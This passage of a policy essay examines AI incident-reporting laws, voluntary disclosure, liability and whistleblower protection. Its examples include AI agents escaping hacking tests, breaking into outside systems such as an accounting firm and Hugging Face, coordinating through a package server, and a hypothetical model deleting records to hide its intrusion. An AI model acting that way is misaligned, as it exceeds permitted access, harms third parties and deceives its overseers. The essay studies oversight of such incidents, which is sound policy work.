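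The fourth kind requires deception, and a model that gets out through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. It probably has if it also deleted the record of its connection to keep the developer from noticing. The developer could still argue that the test was designed to elicit this behavior, though a test of hacking is not obviously a test of whether a model deceives its developer. It could also argue that a break-in at one accounting firm does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty to report may therefore depend on whether the model hid what it did, which would also make the developer less likely to find out.

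Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a deputy director of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, said at an August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An intrusion by one agent at an accounting firm is a much smaller case and is unlikely to meet it either.

New York's law leads to the same result because it uses the same definition. An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer of the hypothetical model could have disputed that there was such evidence, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the event.

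Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does not apply, because an unreleased model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system on the market. Even for a high-risk system, the intrusion would be a serious incident only in certain cases, for example if the copied files contained personal data and the copying infringed rights that EU law protects. The code of practice for general-purpose models is more likely to apply because it specifically mentions cyberattacks. But the developer could argue that this breach was not serious, or that the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

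| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Must the developer report the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Probably not, unless the model deceived its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Same as in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
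| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Without undue delay; 5 days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly |

Most of these definitions depend on harm, so they leave out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, and that California's law covers events that have not yet caused harm only through its clause on deception. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Under these laws, a regulator would hear about the AI equivalent of a plane crash, but not the equivalent of the United flight that descended too early at Dulles and landed safely.

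In August 2026, OpenAI itself proposed widening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company meant "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The proposal would presumably cover the accounting firm's files. But as quoted, it asks for monitoring, which a developer can do without telling anyone what it finds.

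Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere on carrying out SB 53, defends the law as a first step that trusts developers to manage their risks while letting the state check their claims. The state can hardly check claims about incidents it doesn't know about, and the report says that California will have to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

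A wider definition would not necessarily flood the regulator with trivial reports. California's attorney general says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Even if all of them had occurred in one year, that would be fewer than two reports a week, while NASA's aviation system handles around 10,000 a month. To keep out routine alerts, the definition would need a clear boundary, such as an agent gaining access to a system outside the company without permission.

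### Voluntary disclosure and sharing

OpenAI's September 2026 framework for disclosing misalignment filled the gap that the German wiki had exposed, and it gives outsiders standards to hold the company to. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and applies them itself, so the framework does more to keep the company from forgetting to disclose misalignment than to make it disclose when it doesn't want to.

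California's complaint is an early check on how complete OpenAI's public disclosures are. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by mid-November, about a third of those it had described to investigators. No court has tested this claim. The unreported cases may be minor, or OpenAI may still be investigating them, but outsiders can't tell which.

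The Frontier Model Forum is AI developers' closest equivalent to the nuclear operators' institute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. A developer could use the agreement to tell the other members, but not the public, that agents had escaped through a package server.

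This reduces secrecy between member firms, but the forum has much less power than the institute. It does not send teams to inspect its members or rate them for an insurer. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can read the others' warnings without sharing its own incidents, as in the game with five plants. The public can't see what members share, so it can't judge whether the arrangement works.

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies also issued voluntary guidance on control incidents, in which an AI system gets out of its operators' control. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Although voluntary, the guidance may help responders like those at OpenAI in June, who had no accepted category for what they saw.

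Public databases accept a much wider range of events than the laws do. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harm and "near harm", so the break-in at the accounting firm would qualify. The OECD's monitor defines incidents by actual harm. Both preserve accounts that people would otherwise forget, but Sidhu and colleagues note that they rely heavily on news reports or public submissions, so they can only record what somebody has already revealed. The databases also classify events in several different ways, and nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole AI Incident Database, which makes it hard to count how often a particular cause recurs.

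For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways to make AI more secure. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which was testing models for Meta and Google when those companies had incidents. Irregular sells services that some of the recommendations would promote. But incident sharing would also expose problems in its tests, so the firm's interest doesn't obviously explain how sharing ranked.

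### Four models of reporting

Older industries have tried four main ways to get information from the people who have it. Each could work for AI developers in some form.

| Model | Who reports | Who reads the report | What protection the reporter gets | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential no-fault reports, as in aviation | Individual employees | Analysts at a neutral body, then everyone in a version without names | Analysts remove names, and the regulator waives some penalties | With few developers, readers can guess the source; nobody has to act on a report |
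| Independent investigation with published findings | The company notifies investigators, who collect the evidence | Everyone | Courts may not use the investigators' report in suits for damages | Investigators have time for only a few cases, and publish months later |
| Closed industry pool, as with nuclear operators | Member companies | Other members | Members keep reports confidential | Members may hold back; the public and other companies learn nothing |
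| Mandatory reports to a regulator, as under SB 53 | Companies | Officials | The public cannot obtain the report | A narrow definition misses near misses, and officials may not warn other companies |

Confidential reporting mainly reduces the fear of blame. It also helps with structural secrecy, because an engineer can bypass managers who don't understand why a warning matters. It is harder to keep reports confidential in AI because there are so few developers. A detailed report may identify the company, and if ten people there saw the incident, it may narrow the source to those ten. The analysts would have to leave out a lot, although they could usually still describe the fault in the test setup.

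People may also know about problems that automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents before any automated monitor did. These were production incidents, such as outages, so the share may differ for misbehaving agents.

An independent investigator is the best remedy for self-serving accounts of accidents. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to seven days of evidence, but an agency with legal powers could have asked for the records of May and June. Such an agency would also gain experience with incidents at several companies. A small agency could not investigate 80 cases a year at one developer, so it would have to choose a few with wider lessons, including some near misses.

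A closed pool is faster and lets firms share information with each other without publishing it. But the nuclear institute benefited from a strong regulator and from members that hardly competed, and AI developers have neither. Mandatory reporting solves the problem of members keeping quiet if the regulator can find and punish those who do, but other developers learn from the reports only if the regulator passes on the lessons.

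Combining these arrangements can offset some of their weaknesses. A law could require developers to report any unauthorized entry into an outside system to a small technical office within a few days. The office would then send every developer a notice that omits the company's name, such as "An agent in a hacking test reached the internet through a package server. Check whether yours can." An independent body could investigate the most instructive cases and publish the causes later. These measures would not help with incidents the developer has not noticed, like Anthropic's January case.

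### Reasons to withhold, and partial answers

AI developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything immediately. A report on the accounting firm's case might describe a flaw that attackers could use against thousands of other servers. Software companies handle this problem by telling the maker of the faulty software privately, often allowing about 90 days for a repair, and then publishing the details. An AI developer could similarly tell the accounting firm immediately, warn other developers in general terms within days, and publish the method after the repair.

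Delaying disclosure works less well when the weakness is in the model itself. If a certain instruction makes several companies' models attack outside systems, the companies may not have a fix within 90 days or even a year. It is then better to redact the exact instruction, since other developers can look for the behavior in their own models without it.

Redaction can also hide embarrassing facts. SB 53 includes a safeguard against this for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions. The same rule would be useful for voluntary incident reports, which the law does not cover.

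Competition law is another worry, because it restricts what rivals may agree on. Warning each other that agents can escape through a package server should cause companies little difficulty, but also agreeing to postpone their next models would be riskier, even if they did so for safety. The forum's members can reduce the risk by keeping prices, customers and release dates out of their exchanges. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, but it let the exemption lapse for several weeks in late 2025. The exemption also covers hacking methods more clearly than faults in how a company trains its models.

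Liability is probably the hardest obstacle to sharing incident reports. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Other developers' lawyers will notice that OpenAI itself gave investigators the figure of more than 80 incidents. They may also notice that keeping most of these incidents from the public did not protect OpenAI, and that the state is using the lack of disclosure against it.

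SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to ensure that developers report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would add a hypothetical $5 million to a developer's expected legal costs. The penalty would not outweigh that even if the state were certain to discover the failure to report. A developer may still report to protect its reputation or because its managers think it right, but the penalty adds little to these motives.

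A legal safe harbor would reduce the legal risk of reporting. American law already bars courts from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A victim's lawyer can still establish the facts by questioning the pilot's employer or examining the wreckage. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's incident report out of court while letting an accounting firm harmed in the incident sue using its own server logs. The protection should cover only the report itself, since otherwise a company could keep damaging documents out of court by including them in the report. It should also depend on reporting promptly, as pilots' immunity does.

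Neither state offers this protection. In California, the attorney general may handle incident reports and is also the only official who can sue for the penalties. New York's office must consider sending reports to that state's attorney general, who has the same power. A developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies therefore has a reason to conclude that it doesn't. The FAA gave its reporting system to NASA so that the agency collecting reports would not also be the one imposing penalties.

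### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. These employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and a contract cannot take away their right to do so. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

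SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not include an engineer who maintains a package server and notices agents using it as a message board. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a suspected violation of law. But if the intrusion at the accounting firm is not a critical safety incident, failing to report it does not violate SB 53's reporting rule, and the engineer would need to report some other violation, or a danger of catastrophe, to be protected. SB 53's list of protected disclosures also does not include telling a journalist or an engineer at another company.

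Large developers must also have an internal channel through which covered employees can raise these concerns anonymously. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, which makes the report less likely to disappear into what ESReDA called a "black hole". It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

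This is the part of SB 53 that deals most directly with structural secrecy, because it gets a warning to the top of the company even if the managers in between don't think it's important. Quarterly reporting may be too slow, though, since only 46 days passed at OpenAI between the first warning and the break-in.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labor law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider group, including contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. But it too protects people who report breaches of the law, and a near miss that no law requires a developer to report may not count as a breach.
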